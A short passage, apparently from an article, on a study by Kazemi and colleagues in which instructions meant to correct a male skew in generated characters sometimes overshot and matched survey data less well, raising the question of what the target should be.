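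Kazemi and colleagues ran into this conflict when they tried to correct the male shift with instructions. The instructions reduced the shift, but some produced too many women, and the characters matched the survey less well. Whether that is an improvement depends on the target. For a company that doesn't want its model to assign a gender at all, both the original and the corrected characters would be wrong.
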